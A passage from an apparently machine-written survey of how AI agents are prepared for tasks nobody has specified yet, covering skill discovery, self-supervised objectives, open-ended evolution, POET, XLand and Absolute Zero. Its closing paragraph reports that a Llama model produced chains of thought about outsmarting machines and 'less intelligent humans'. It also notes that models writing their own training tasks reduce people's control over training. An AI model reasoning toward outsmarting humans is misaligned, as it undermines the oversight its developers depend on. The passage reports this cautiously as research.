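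Using temporal distance still depends on an assumption about which differences matter. If the lamp has 1,000 settings and the agent can move through them only one at a time, the ends of the dial are 999 steps apart, much further than the rooms, so METRA would favour the lamp. An emergency stop button may be only one step away and still be the most important thing in the room. Much of the evidence for METRA comes from robots that have to move around, where distance is a natural measure of success. Park and colleagues say that they have not tested METRA in other kinds of environment, such as Atari games, and that it assumes the environment's rules don't change. METRA's map also treats the distance between two states as the same in both directions, which is a poor fit for actions that are hard to undo.

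Another option is to let a task determine which skills are worth learning. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) contrasts its agent, Wayfarer, with methods such as METRA that learn skills first and a controller afterwards. Wayfarer learns skills from the experience it gathers while attempting the task, and the new skills then change what it can attempt. This approach doesn't need a separate measure of diversity, but it does need a task, and a developer preparing for unknown tasks doesn't have one.

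### Letting a model judge

A network could also learn the descriptor from recordings of behaviour, for example by compressing each recording into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original as closely as possible. The developer then doesn't have to list the relevant features, but the network will keep whatever accounts for most of the variation. If a television in room A is always on, the descriptor may record the picture on the screen and leave out whether the agent is holding a cup. METRA's map is also a learned descriptor, but it is trained to reflect travel time rather than to reconstruct recordings.

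A developer could instead use a language model to rate whether a difference would interest people. Given descriptions of the skills in the three-room example, the model would probably rate visits to three rooms as more varied than three settings of one lamp. Lintunen's framework could use such ratings as its similarity function. They would add a lot of knowledge about what people tend to want without the developer having to write it down.

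But this turns the model's judgements into a training target, so the agent may learn behaviours that sound varied when described but differ little in practice. Because those judgements come largely from what people have written, they are likely to be most useful for tasks that resemble familiar ones and least useful for tasks that depend on differences nobody has yet had reason to notice.

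## Self-supervised tasks learned before they are needed

A developer who distrusts every measure of diversity may still have a lot of data, such as recordings of an environment, photographs or text. Self-supervised learning creates training tasks from that data, for example by hiding part of each record and training a system to predict the hidden part. The predictions are not useful in themselves, since the data already contain the answers, but the developer hopes that a system that predicts correctly will have learned something that later tasks also need.

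Before it knows its task, an agent may learn a *representation*, a network's internal description of its input. A network that can tell doors from walls can use this ability in any task that involves leaving a room. The agent may also learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action, or part of a solution. For example, someone who knows the way to the town centre knows most of the way to every shop there.

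In the three-room example, suppose the agent has tried the doors many times without reward and has learned a model that predicts which room comes next. When given the task $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$, it uses the model to look for the door that leads to B. The model also helps when doors are unreliable. Skills trained to maximise mutual information left out the door most likely to lead to C, but a model trained on all the doors learns the odds for that one too, so the agent can choose it when the task is "reach C".

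The model doesn't help if someone asks for the room with blue walls, because it predicts rooms and not colours. An agent trained to predict everything its camera records would have to predict wall colours, but also every crack and shadow, and a network of limited size may use most of its capacity on those.

### Extra tasks beside a main one

Researchers first used such exercises in deep reinforcement learning to support a main task that they already knew. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, trained an agent called UNREAL to play games from screen images. They added several *auxiliary losses*, terms for extra tasks, to the loss for the game itself:

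$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{game}} + \lambda_1 \sum_c \mathcal{L}^{(c)}_{\text{pixels}} + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_3\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

The numbers $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set how much each extra task counts. For the pixel term, the researchers divided the middle of the screen into 400 small squares, and for each square $c$ the agent learned which actions would change its pixels the most. For the reward term, it looked at three frames and predicted whether the next would bring a positive reward, a negative one or none. Rewards were rare, so the researchers picked the examples to make half of them contain one. The last term gave the agent more practice at estimating values from stored experience. (AI safety researchers also use auxiliary rewards, but to penalise side effects.)

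The agent never acted on its pixel-changing policies. They mattered only because they shared most of their network with the policy that played the game. Jaderberg and colleagues explain the idea with a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. It has to learn to pick up red objects, move towards them, or cry until its parents bring one, and these skills are also useful for other goals.

On 13 levels of a three-dimensional game called Labyrinth, the extra tasks raised the average score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. The agent needed about a tenth of the experience to match the ordinary agent's best score. In three of the mazes, learning to control changes in the image was a better extra task than learning to predict them, which was better than learning to reconstruct the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but gave a lower final score than using no extra task. The researchers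 suspect that it made the network concentrate on scenery, since rewarding objects were rarely in view.

Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, found something similar with photographs. They wanted a classifier that worked on pictures from two sources that looked different, but had labels for only one source. They got the best results then known on four of seven standard benchmarks by also training the classifier to recognise how far a picture had been rotated, whether it was upside down, and where a cropped patch came from. Training it to colour in grey pictures or remove noise hardly helped and sometimes did harm.

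Sun and colleagues explain the difference by what information each task forces the network to retain. To restore exact pixels, the network has to encode brightness, which changes between noon and dusk even when the scene doesn't. To predict how far an image has been rotated, it can ignore brightness, because the answer is the same in any light. Ignoring brightness is useful if the later task is recognising objects, but not if it is estimating the time of day from a photograph. Choosing a self-supervised task therefore involves judging which differences between images will matter later.

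### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the self-supervised task is the whole objective, and people decide what to use the system for afterwards. The best-known case is next-word prediction, the first stage in training most large language models. The training loss is the average number of bits of surprise per word:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

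Here $w_t$ is the $t$-th word and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to it given the words before it. In practice, models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A word assigned a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one assigned 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits.

*Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback* (Ke and Fanti, 2026) describes this loss as a fixed proxy task. The task scales well because it needs no human labeling, but people judge the finished model by what it can do rather than by its loss.

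The proxy works as well as it does because many tasks already occur in text. A model has to add to continue "The train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", and it has to translate to continue a French sentence followed by "in English:". A user can then pose a task zero-shot, without a reward function, by writing the beginning of a text in which that task comes up.

Next-word prediction also contains a hidden prior over tasks. An ability lowers the loss in proportion to how often it comes up and how many bits it saves each time. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and being able to add saves 3 bits on each. Learning to add then lowers the average loss by 0.00003 bits. A formatting habit that affects one word in 100 and saves only 0.01 bits each time lowers it by 0.0001 bits, more than three times as much. A model with enough capacity and training can learn both,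 so this matters less for large models. But how much each task counts depends on what people write about, so skills they rarely describe, such as how hard to grip an egg, count for little.

Many other objectives are possible for the same text. *AANG* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2022) breaks objectives down into four choices: which text to use, whether to damage it first, which surrounding words the model may see, and what it must predict. The GPT models read undamaged text from left to right and predict the next token. The language model BERT sees the words on both sides of a gap and fills it in. Combining the options in every possible way produces many objectives, most of which nobody had tried.

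### Tasks that a system sets itself

A system can also use unlabelled data to practise learning new tasks. Eysenbach and Gupta propose this method, called unsupervised meta-learning, as a replacement for hand-built task distributions. With images, a program groups similar pictures, then trains the system to tell a few randomly chosen groups apart after seeing only a few examples of each. Each random choice of groups makes a new task. In reinforcement learning, the agent explores without a reward, and a program groups the agent's behaviours and turns each group into a reward function.

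The designer must still decide how often the system should practise each task. Suppose that an agent must find which of the three rooms holds the reward by trial and error, doesn't remember its failed attempts, and chooses rooms in the same proportions as it practised reaching them. If it practised A, B and C in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%, it needs on average 1.7 attempts to find a reward in A, 3.3 in B and 10 in C. With equal practice it needs an average of 3 for each room, and any other split would raise the average above 3 for at least one room.

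Eysenbach and Gupta report that, for learners without memory and under some restrictions on the tasks, practising all tasks equally often minimises the worst-case regret. Drawing tasks evenly is hard in a large environment, but they show that skills trained with mutual information, as in DIAYN, are a workable approximation. In two simulated environments, agents that practised on such tasks learned new ones faster than agents that started from scratch. The regret result may not extend to learners with memory. An agent that remembers which rooms it has tried needs at most three attempts in any order, so it gains less from practising all tasks equally often.

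In *Diverse Distributions of Self-Supervised Tasks for Meta-Learning in NLP* (2021), Bansal, Gunasekaran and colleagues studied how much the choice of practice tasks matters for language. A program can make such tasks from plain text. For example, it can delete two chosen words wherever they occur, and the system then learns to sort the sentences by which word is missing. They built several collections of tasks that differed in diversity, difficulty, type, subject matter and order of presentation, and all five factors affected the results. On 20 later tasks with few labelled examples, their approach raised average accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points over the previous unsupervised method. On one benchmark, it performed about as well as methods that had used labelled data.

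Changing the exercises produced the gain without any labels for the later tasks. However, the researchers had to test on those 20 tasks to find out which collections worked.

### Practising tasks that were within reach

*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective kind of practice. Someone looking for coffee in a new neighbourhood may pass a gym and a grocery shop, and can later find them quickly. The paper suggests that people use the walk to the café as a starting point for imagining how they would have reached the other places. These imagined trips are *preemptive tasks*, which a system practises before anyone asks for them. The paper's algorithm, *Multitask Preplay*, has an agent practise in the same way.

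The agent has a network that estimates $Q(s, a, g)$, the discounted reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a stretch of past experience from memory, along with the goal $g$ that the agent was pursuing.
2. At each state in it, draw another goal $g'$ that was within reach.
3. From that state, simulate a short run towards $g'$ using a model of the environment.
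4. Use the simulated run to update the estimates for both $g'$ and $g$.
5. Use the real experience to update the estimates for other known goals as well.

In its simplest form, an update moves $Q(s, a, g')$ closer to

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $r$ is the reward for $g'$ on the way there. Value therefore spreads backwards from the goal, one step at a time. Suppose the corridor from the hub to room A has a side door three steps along, and a storeroom lies two steps beyond it. The agent has walked to A but never entered the storeroom. A simulated run from the side door reaches the storeroom on its second step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1, going through the side door is worth 0.9. Further updates along the remembered corridor give a value of $0.9^4$, or 0.66, for setting off from the hub. If someone later asks for something from the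 storeroom, the agent can simply follow the highest values, without planning or further training.

Neither Dyna nor Hindsight Experience Replay would have learned about the storeroom. Dyna, an older algorithm, also simulates from remembered states, but only for the goal the agent was already pursuing. Hindsight Experience Replay learns about other goals only if the agent happened to reach them.

Multitask Preplay has two safeguards against the errors that can come from learning about one goal using actions taken for another. The full algorithm passes reward back over many steps at once, but it stops where a recorded action differs from the one the network currently rates highest for $g'$, and uses the network's own estimate there instead. It also lowers the values of actions that don't appear in the record. Otherwise, the network could overrate an action that the agent never tries, and nothing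 would correct the mistake.

### Do people practise in advance?

Carvalho and colleagues tested the idea on people, with 100 participants in each experiment. The participants steered a triangle through mazes to fetch certain objects, and then had to fetch an object they had not been asked to fetch before. The researchers treated a slow response as a sign of planning.

In the first experiment, the familiar route to the new object was longer than the best one. People still used it 62.4% of the time, and they made their first move sooner when they did. In the second, a shortcut opened before the test. The best route using it took 55 steps and the old route took 61, but people still took the old route 62.8% of the time.

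The Multitask Preplay agent kept to the old route 99.5% of the time. Depth-first search, a standard planner that follows one route as far as it goes before trying another, did so 39.0% of the time. Carvalho and colleagues see this as support for Multitask Preplay, but the human figure is nearer to the planner's. People may also have kept to a route they knew for other reasons; the researchers mention that unknown paths can seem risky.

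The response times are better evidence. In the third experiment, people responded sooner at a familiar spot 56 steps from the goal than at an unfamiliar spot 44 steps away, although the longer route should take more planning. In the fourth experiment, people were placed at the point where they would have to leave a path they knew. The route from there to the goal didn't overlap with their earlier routes, yet they responded sooner than in a new part of the maze with a route of the same length. They did so even when nobody had told them during training which object they would have to fetch. That version is the most relevant to unknown tasks, since in most of the others people knew the test object in advance and had an obvious reason to prepare. But people may also orient themselves faster in a place they know, which would shorten the first response without any advance practice.

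A fifth experiment was set in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. People reused a familiar route about as often when they knew which gemstone they would be sent for (67.1% of the time) as when they didn't (67.3%).

The method's benefit was clearer in artificial agents. In the shortcut experiment, the Multitask Preplay agent reached the new object 97.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Hindsight Experience Replay and 7.7% for an agent with successor features. In another experiment, agents trained on the full Craftax game, which has many connected subtasks, such as making a pickaxe before mining, and were tested on 10,000 new maps. The number of training maps was increased up to 512 while the total amount of experience stayed the same. Multitask Preplay did better on the new maps as the number of training maps grew, but Dyna, with the same amount of simulation, eventually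 did worse. Agents without simulation also did worse than Multitask Preplay, even with ten times as much real experience.

Much of the benefit depended on certain objects regularly appearing near each other. When the researchers placed objects at random, performance on new maps fell. In the standard version of the game, a more powerful network trained with a different method completed more subtasks per attempt, though Multitask Preplay completed a wider range of them over many attempts.

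The agents also had a perfect simulator, whereas a robot would have to learn an imperfect one. They had a list of possible goals that included the test objects and, in the full game, a program that identified which subtasks were currently possible. Multitask Preplay can therefore prepare an agent for tasks that nobody has requested yet, but only if those tasks are on the list. If the list is very long, someone also has to decide which goals to simulate in the limited time available. Carvalho and colleagues drew goals with equal probability and suggest choosing them by likely future relevance instead, which would require an estimate of $P(T)$.

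### When a self-supervised task teaches the right thing

*Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) gives exact conditions under which a self-supervised task prepares a system for a later one. Let $X_1$ be the part of the data the system sees, $X_2$ the part it must predict, and $Y$ the label needed later. In the paper's example, $X_1$ is a picture, $X_2$ is its background colour, and $Y$ is whether it shows a desert, a forest or the sea.

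The main condition is *conditional independence*: once you know $Y$, $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$. If you know that the picture shows a forest, for instance, the details of the trees don't help you guess the colour. The best prediction of $X_2$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1] = \sum_y P(Y = y \mid X_1)\; \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid Y = y]$$

The system's prediction is a mixture of the average colours of deserts, forests and seas, weighted by how likely each label is for this picture. Suppose the average amounts of yellow, green and blue are $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ for deserts, $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ for forests and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ for seas. If the system predicts $(0.45, 0.45, 0.1)$, the picture must be equally likely to show a desert or a forest, and can't show the sea. The system has learned the probabilities of labels that it was never given, and a linear formula can extract them from its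 predictions.

This also requires that no label's average be a weighted sum of the other labels' averages. If the labels included meadows, and meadows were as green as forests, predicting colour would never teach the system to tell the two apart. The model of the three rooms, which never learned about wall colour, had the same problem.

Exact conditional independence is rare. Forests change colour in autumn, so a picture of one contains further clues. Lee and colleagues therefore allow for hidden variables such as the season, and for some remaining dependence. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error on the later task is then at most

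$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{CI}}^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{\beta^2}$$

The first term is the error from learning from only $n$ labelled examples, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels and $d$ is the number of quantities in $X_2$. In the second, $\epsilon_{\text{CI}}$ measures how far the data are from conditional independence. In the third, $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ measures how imperfectly the system learned the self-supervised task. The number $\beta$ is larger when $X_2$ is more closely related to the label.

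More pretraining can reduce only the third term. The second depends on how the self-supervised task relates to the later one, so it stays the same however well the system learns to predict. If the later task is to say whether a picture contains a dog, background colour is nearly irrelevant, so $\beta$ is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful. A developer who doesn't know $Y$ can't check either condition. The result concerns learning from a few labelled examples, so it doesn't by itself guarantee zero-shot performance.

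### Equal loss, unequal performance

Developers of language models often compare them by pretraining loss, because a lower loss usually goes with better results on later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where the loss does not predict those results. They generated artificial text from known rules, and more realistic text from an existing language model with a reduced vocabulary. For both kinds of text, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could achieve. They then trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to that minimum.

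Models with almost the same loss performed differently on later tasks in three situations. Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling improved later performance. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Ordinary training gave better results than a procedure designed to preserve the loss while making the model less useful.

This is possible because a network can organise information in ways that help with later tasks but that its loss doesn't measure. A lookup table that describes each sentence only by the correct probabilities for its missing words would have a perfect loss, but Liu and colleagues found that a simple classifier did better with a trained network's internal descriptions than with these probabilities. Similarly, the three-room agent earned the same training score whether it learned "go where the number is highest" or "always go to A".

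Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training algorithm. Among models with equal loss, ordinary training tends to find *flat* solutions, where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss, and flatter models did better on the later tasks. Training therefore provides a benefit that developers didn't put into the objective. The size of the effect in today's models is uncertain, because they tested models of only up to 730 million parameters and couldn't get close to the minimum loss on real large-scale text.

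### Using examples of the later task

If the loss is an incomplete guide, developers can choose a self-supervised task by its effect on a task they care about. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (Goldfeder, So and Lipson, 2025) does this for image classification. One network generates extra labels for the images, and a second learns to predict them alongside the real labels. The first network is rewarded when the second predicts the real labels well. Accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 71.9% without extra labels and 75.5% with extra labels made by people.

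Dery and colleagues compare tasks by their *gradients*. A task's gradient lists how fast its loss rises as each of the network's weights increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The researchers prove an upper bound on a trained model's error on new examples of the main task, and the bound shrinks as the self-supervised task's gradient gets closer to the main task's. Their method adjusts the mixture of self-supervised objectives accordingly, and it beat strong alternatives on four of five language tasks.

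Ke and Fanti apply a similar idea during pretraining. In *Pre-training isn’t bitter enough* (2026), Ke and Fanti point out that developers normally choose the self-supervised task by hand, complete a long training run, test the model, and only then revise the task. Their method, *V-pretraining*, adjusts the task as training proceeds. It scores a candidate by the inner product of two gradients:

$$V = g_{\text{down}}^\top\, g_{\text{pre}}$$

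Here $g_{\text{pre}}$ is the gradient of the self-supervised loss and $g_{\text{down}}$ is the gradient of the loss on a small sample of the later task. A training step of size $\eta$ on the self-supervised task lowers the later task's loss by approximately $\eta V$. Suppose a network has two weights, $g_{\text{down}}$ is $(3, 1)$ and $\eta$ is 0.01. A self-supervised task with gradient $(1, 0)$ has $V = 3$, so one step on it should lower the later loss by about 0.03. A task with gradient $(-1, 1)$ has $V = -2$, so one step on it should raise the later loss by about 0.02.

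For language, a small additional network called the designer changes the targets for next-word prediction. It can move some of the true next word's target probability, normally 1, to a few other words to which the language model already assigns high probability. The designer learns to make $V$ large. The language model trains only on the resulting prediction task, never directly on the sample.

Ke and Fanti continued the pretraining of several Qwen language models on mathematical text, with 1,024 school-level maths problems as the sample. Both methods had the same computing time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new maths problems of the same kind and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that was not part of the sample.

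| Model size (parameters) | Maths, ordinary | Maths, V-pretraining | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, V-pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.2 | 22.7 | 38.1 | 35.0 |
| 4 billion | 56.5 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| 7 billion | 65.3 | 66.2 | 58.8 | 58.7 |

The improvement seems to come from the gradient comparison. When the researchers replaced $g_{\text{down}}$ with random numbers in the 4-billion-parameter model, its maths score fell to 54.3%, below the score from ordinary training. Spreading the target probability evenly over likely words gave 54.6%. The advantage shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8 when they removed text resembling the test problems from the training data. The guarantee also covers only a single small step, so a series of steps that each look good may still produce a bad result.

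The smallest model gained 3.5 points in maths but lost 3.1 on the broader test. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, because the sample was a proxy for everything the model might later have to do but contained only maths.

A developer preparing for unknown tasks doesn't have a sample of them. One response is to collect examples of many different tasks and combine their gradients:

$$g_{\text{down}} = \sum_j \omega_j\, g_j$$

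Ke and Fanti tried this with maths, programming and general instructions. The maths score rose from 44.3% to 45.3% and the MMLU score from 41.9% to 42.2%, while the score on a programming test stayed at 4.0%. But someone has to choose the weights $\omega_j$, which play the same role as the probabilities $P(T)$.

V-pretraining also doesn't work if the developer assumes nothing about the later task. If the developer considers every direction for that task's gradient as likely as its opposite, the average gradient is zero, and every self-supervised task gets a score of zero. V-pretraining then gives no basis for preferring next-word prediction to any other task, which is the no-free-lunch result again.

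## Open-ended evolution as a substitute for an objective

Priors, diversity measures and self-supervised tasks all require the developer to choose something in advance, and that choice limits what the system becomes ready for. Biological evolution had no developer, yet its products sometimes thrive in conditions their ancestors never met. For example, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, then spread through the waterways and outcompeted native species. Lehman and colleagues take such cases as evidence that a search can produce robustness to the unforeseen without anyone writing a formula for it. They suggest building a process that keeps producing new variants and new challenges and discards whatever fails to cope.

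### Diversify and filter

In diversify-and-filter, a population contains many different ways of getting by, and each one amounts to a bet on what the future will require. Unplanned problems arise, the variants that can't handle them die out, and the survivors give rise to new variants. Lehman and colleagues see the same pattern in science, where researchers propose many hypotheses and experiments eliminate most of them. They attribute evolution's robustness to four factors:

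1. Persistence is the filter. A lineage lasts only while its members survive and reproduce, and there is no date after which failures stop counting. By contrast, a reinforcement learning agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives a disaster 100 steps away about 1/38,000 of the weight of an immediate one.
2. Evolution keeps many differing bets alive at once, because organisms can escape competitors and predators by taking up new ways of life.
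3. Organisms create novelty for one another. High branches are an opportunity for giraffes, and a faster predator is a new problem for its prey.
4. The search space is open. Mutations can change any part of an organism, including how its brain learns, whereas researchers usually fix the learning algorithm before training starts.

Such a filter can favour robustness without measuring it. Suppose that 990 lineages each have a 90% chance of surviving each century, and 10 others each have a 99% chance. After 50 centuries, about 5 of the 990 and 6 of the 10 remain. The robust lineages have grown from 1% of the total to more than half.

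The calculation assumes that the same lineages do well every century. If each century's challenge had nothing in common with the last, the survivors would just have been lucky, and their past survival would not help predict their future survival. Lehman and colleagues rely on the Lindy effect, the idea that something adaptable that has lasted a long time is likely to last longer. Their own examples are mixed. The coelacanth, a fish, has persisted for 400 million years. Trilobites lasted for more than 200 million years, then declined when jawed fish arrived with better ways of feeding and moving.

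A population can be robust even if its individuals are not. Evolution as a whole would probably survive a full-scale nuclear war, as Lehman and colleagues point out, but any particular species might not. A developer who releases a self-driving car needs that car to handle the first strange object it meets, but a filter works by letting failures happen. Variety would still make cars less likely to fail together. If hundreds of cars run the same policy, the same rare weather can make them all fail on the same day.

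The immune system is a more encouraging model, which Mani Hamidi used as an example in a talk described in Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light*. The body produces antibodies through variation and selection, and some of them work against germs that neither the person nor their ancestors encountered. This is practical because the body loses little when it discards a useless antibody. A developer also loses little when a candidate fails in a simulation, but then the challenges come from the simulation rather than the world.

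Lehman and colleagues concede that the central claim is untested in artificial systems. The obvious place to test it is artificial life, which builds simulated worlds such as Avida and Polyworld where creatures evolve and compete for resources. Some of these populations have adapted to sudden changes, but Lehman and colleagues know of no study that tests whether such a world produces robustness to the unknown. Nobody has built one that keeps producing innovations for long. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms aren't open-ended, because all their candidates compete on a single score and the population soon converges on similar solutions.

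They also suggest smaller first steps. A developer could train a varied set of policies with SMERL, then eliminate those that fail on unusual cases written by people or language models. A developer could also order a language model's training text by date, so that competing models face each period's new topics in turn.

### Novelty search

Novelty search is one of the simplest algorithms to come out of this line of thought. It ignores how well a policy does at any task and rewards it for behaving differently from earlier policies. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, write the quantity it maximises as

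$$\Phi(\theta) = \text{dist}(b_\theta, \mathcal{B}_{\text{archive}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $b_\theta$ describes its behaviour, and the archive holds behaviours the search has already found.

Suppose a robot starts next to its goal but with a wall in between, and the only way round begins by leading away from the goal. If training rewards the robot for ending up close to the goal, it will press against the wall, because the detour would first lower its score. If training instead rewards novelty, measured by where the robot ends up, stopping at the wall earns a reward only the first few times. Once the archive of past end positions contains many near the wall, the robot has to go further to earn a reward, and it may eventually find its way round. Researchers in this field call the positions along the detour *stepping stones*, intermediate discoveries whose use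 becomes clear only later.

As with other diversity measures, the result depends on how the designer describes behaviour. If the description includes a television showing random static, the search can get stuck on it forever because every picture is new (the *noisy TV problem*). A walking robot can also fall over in an enormous number of ways, and it learns nothing useful from most of them.

### Evolvability

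Organisms and other systems also differ in *evolvability*, the ability to produce useful new variants quickly. Lehman and colleagues give the example of mutations that produce a sixth working finger on each hand. Bone, muscle and nerve don't have to evolve again, because the body already has a developmental programme for making fingers.

For example, suppose two animals run equally fast, but one gene controls the length of all four legs in the first, while each leg has its own gene in the second. If the ground becomes swampy and longer legs become an advantage, the first animal's descendants need one mutation and the second's need four. If each mutation occurs in one birth in 10,000, all four occur together in only one birth in $10^{16}$. The second lineage could acquire them one at a time, but an animal with one long leg would probably run worse than its parents.

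These two animals run equally fast, so a measure of present performance can't distinguish them, but selection over many generations can because it removes lineages that change too slowly. Evolvability is therefore a plausible way to prepare for unknown tasks. However, it benefits descendants and not the individual that first walks into the swamp, so in machine learning terms it is closer to fast retraining than to zero-shot adaptation.

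### POET

POET applies these ideas to environments as well as agents. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross two-dimensional obstacle courses. The algorithm keeps a growing collection of courses, each paired with an agent, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy some of the existing courses and change them slightly, for example by widening a gap.
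2. Try the agents on the new courses. Discard the courses that are too easy or too hard, and give preference to those that differ from earlier ones.
3. Train each agent on its own course.
4. Try agents on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and the algorithm accepts courses on which the best agent scores between 20 and 80. If the best agent scores 55 on a new course with a narrow gap and 3 on one with a very wide gap, the algorithm accepts only the first. After some training on the narrow gap, the best agent may score 25 on the wide one, and the algorithm would then accept that course too. The accepted courses therefore become harder although the score range stays fixed.

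The fourth step helps agents escape from bad habits. An agent on flat ground might learn to shuffle along on one knee, and small changes to that gait may only slow it down, so more training there may not help. An agent that trains among obstacles has to stand up to get over them. If it is then tested on the flat course and walks faster than the shuffling agent, it replaces that agent. Nobody needs to know beforehand that training among obstacles will improve walking on flat ground.

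POET has two problems as a preparation for unknown tasks. First, it produces a population of specialists, and Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) observe in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* that it has no clear mechanism for reusing what these specialists have learned on an unseen task. PAIRED, by contrast, trains a single protagonist for that purpose. Second, all of POET's courses involve walking over obstacles, so a walker never practises a different kind of task, such as opening a door. Momennejad and Raileanu make the same criticism of open-ended systems generally, which typically learn to handle variation within one environment or one generated family of games.

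A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), aims for a process that, given enough computation, produces and solves increasingly diverse and complex challenges without limit. The model is nature, where giraffes and caterpillars both solve the challenge of eating leaves on trees. The paper acknowledges that balancing creativity with optimisation was still difficult in the original POET.

### XLand and AdA

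DeepMind took a similar approach with much larger sets of tasks. XLand, from 2021, is a three-dimensional world in which a program generates both the terrain and the rules of the game. DeepMind trained its 2023 agent, AdA, in the successor, XLand2. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that XLand2 has 25 billion possible task variants and that the training process favoured those with the most potential for learning.

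AdA learned to handle more and more environments that the researchers had kept out of training, some at the first attempt and others after a little practice. After about a month of training, new abilities became less frequent. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

The levelling off is informative because AdA had 25 billion tasks available and could not have run out. But the number of tasks is a poor measure of how many different things an agent has to learn. A combination lock with ten dials has 10 billion settings and is still only one kind of puzzle. AdA's results are good evidence that broad training prepares an agent for unseen games from the same generator, which is generalisation to new tasks of a known kind.

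### A language model that writes its own exercises

Language models can invent a much wider range of tasks than a program that moves walls or widens gaps. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both writes programming exercises and solves them. Depending on the exercise, the solver must predict a program's output for a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs.

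The proposer sees some of its earlier exercises and a request for something different. A computer then runs the proposed program twice, rejects it if it crashes or gives inconsistent results, and records the correct answer. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{propose}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{solve}}\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two roles, and $r_{\text{solve}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To calculate $r_{\text{propose}}$, the solver attempts the exercise several times. If it always fails or always succeeds, the proposer gets 0. Otherwise, the proposer gets 1 minus the share of successful attempts. (There are also penalties for badly formatted responses.)

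Zhao and colleagues intend this to favour exercises of moderate difficulty. Taken literally, the rule gives the highest reward when the solver succeeds just once. But an exercise that hard will often produce no successes at all, and then the proposer gets nothing. If $p$ is the solver's true chance of success and it makes eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$:

| Solver's chance of success | Proposer's average reward |
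|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The best exercise is one the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, that exercise becomes too easy, so the proposer has to write harder ones, much as POET's courses become harder.

The next table gives the models' average scores on standard coding and maths tests, none of which they had trained on in this process.

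| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4, beating the previous best for comparable models, 48.6, which came from a model trained on 57,000 examples chosen by people. Most of its gain was in maths, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its exercises were about code. Similar models that had practised on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths. The model's training therefore transferred to tasks it didn't include.

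"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, which probably explains why they could invent sensible exercises. The gains also varied with the starting model. Llama gained 4.5 points from human-chosen maths problems but less from its own exercises. Every exercise is also a program that gives the same output each time it runs, so the model never practises handling an ambiguous request or an unreliable machine.

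Zhao and colleagues also reported that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they called an "uh-oh moment". A forum post by alapmi quotes one about wanting to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". This doesn't show that the model had such a goal, since language models can reproduce ideas from their training text. But the training rewards depended only on the exercises and answers, so they didn't discourage such reasoning when the answers were right. As alapmi points out, methods for shaping a model's behaviour usually assume that people control the training tasks, while here the model generates them.

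### Choosing tasks by watching the agent play

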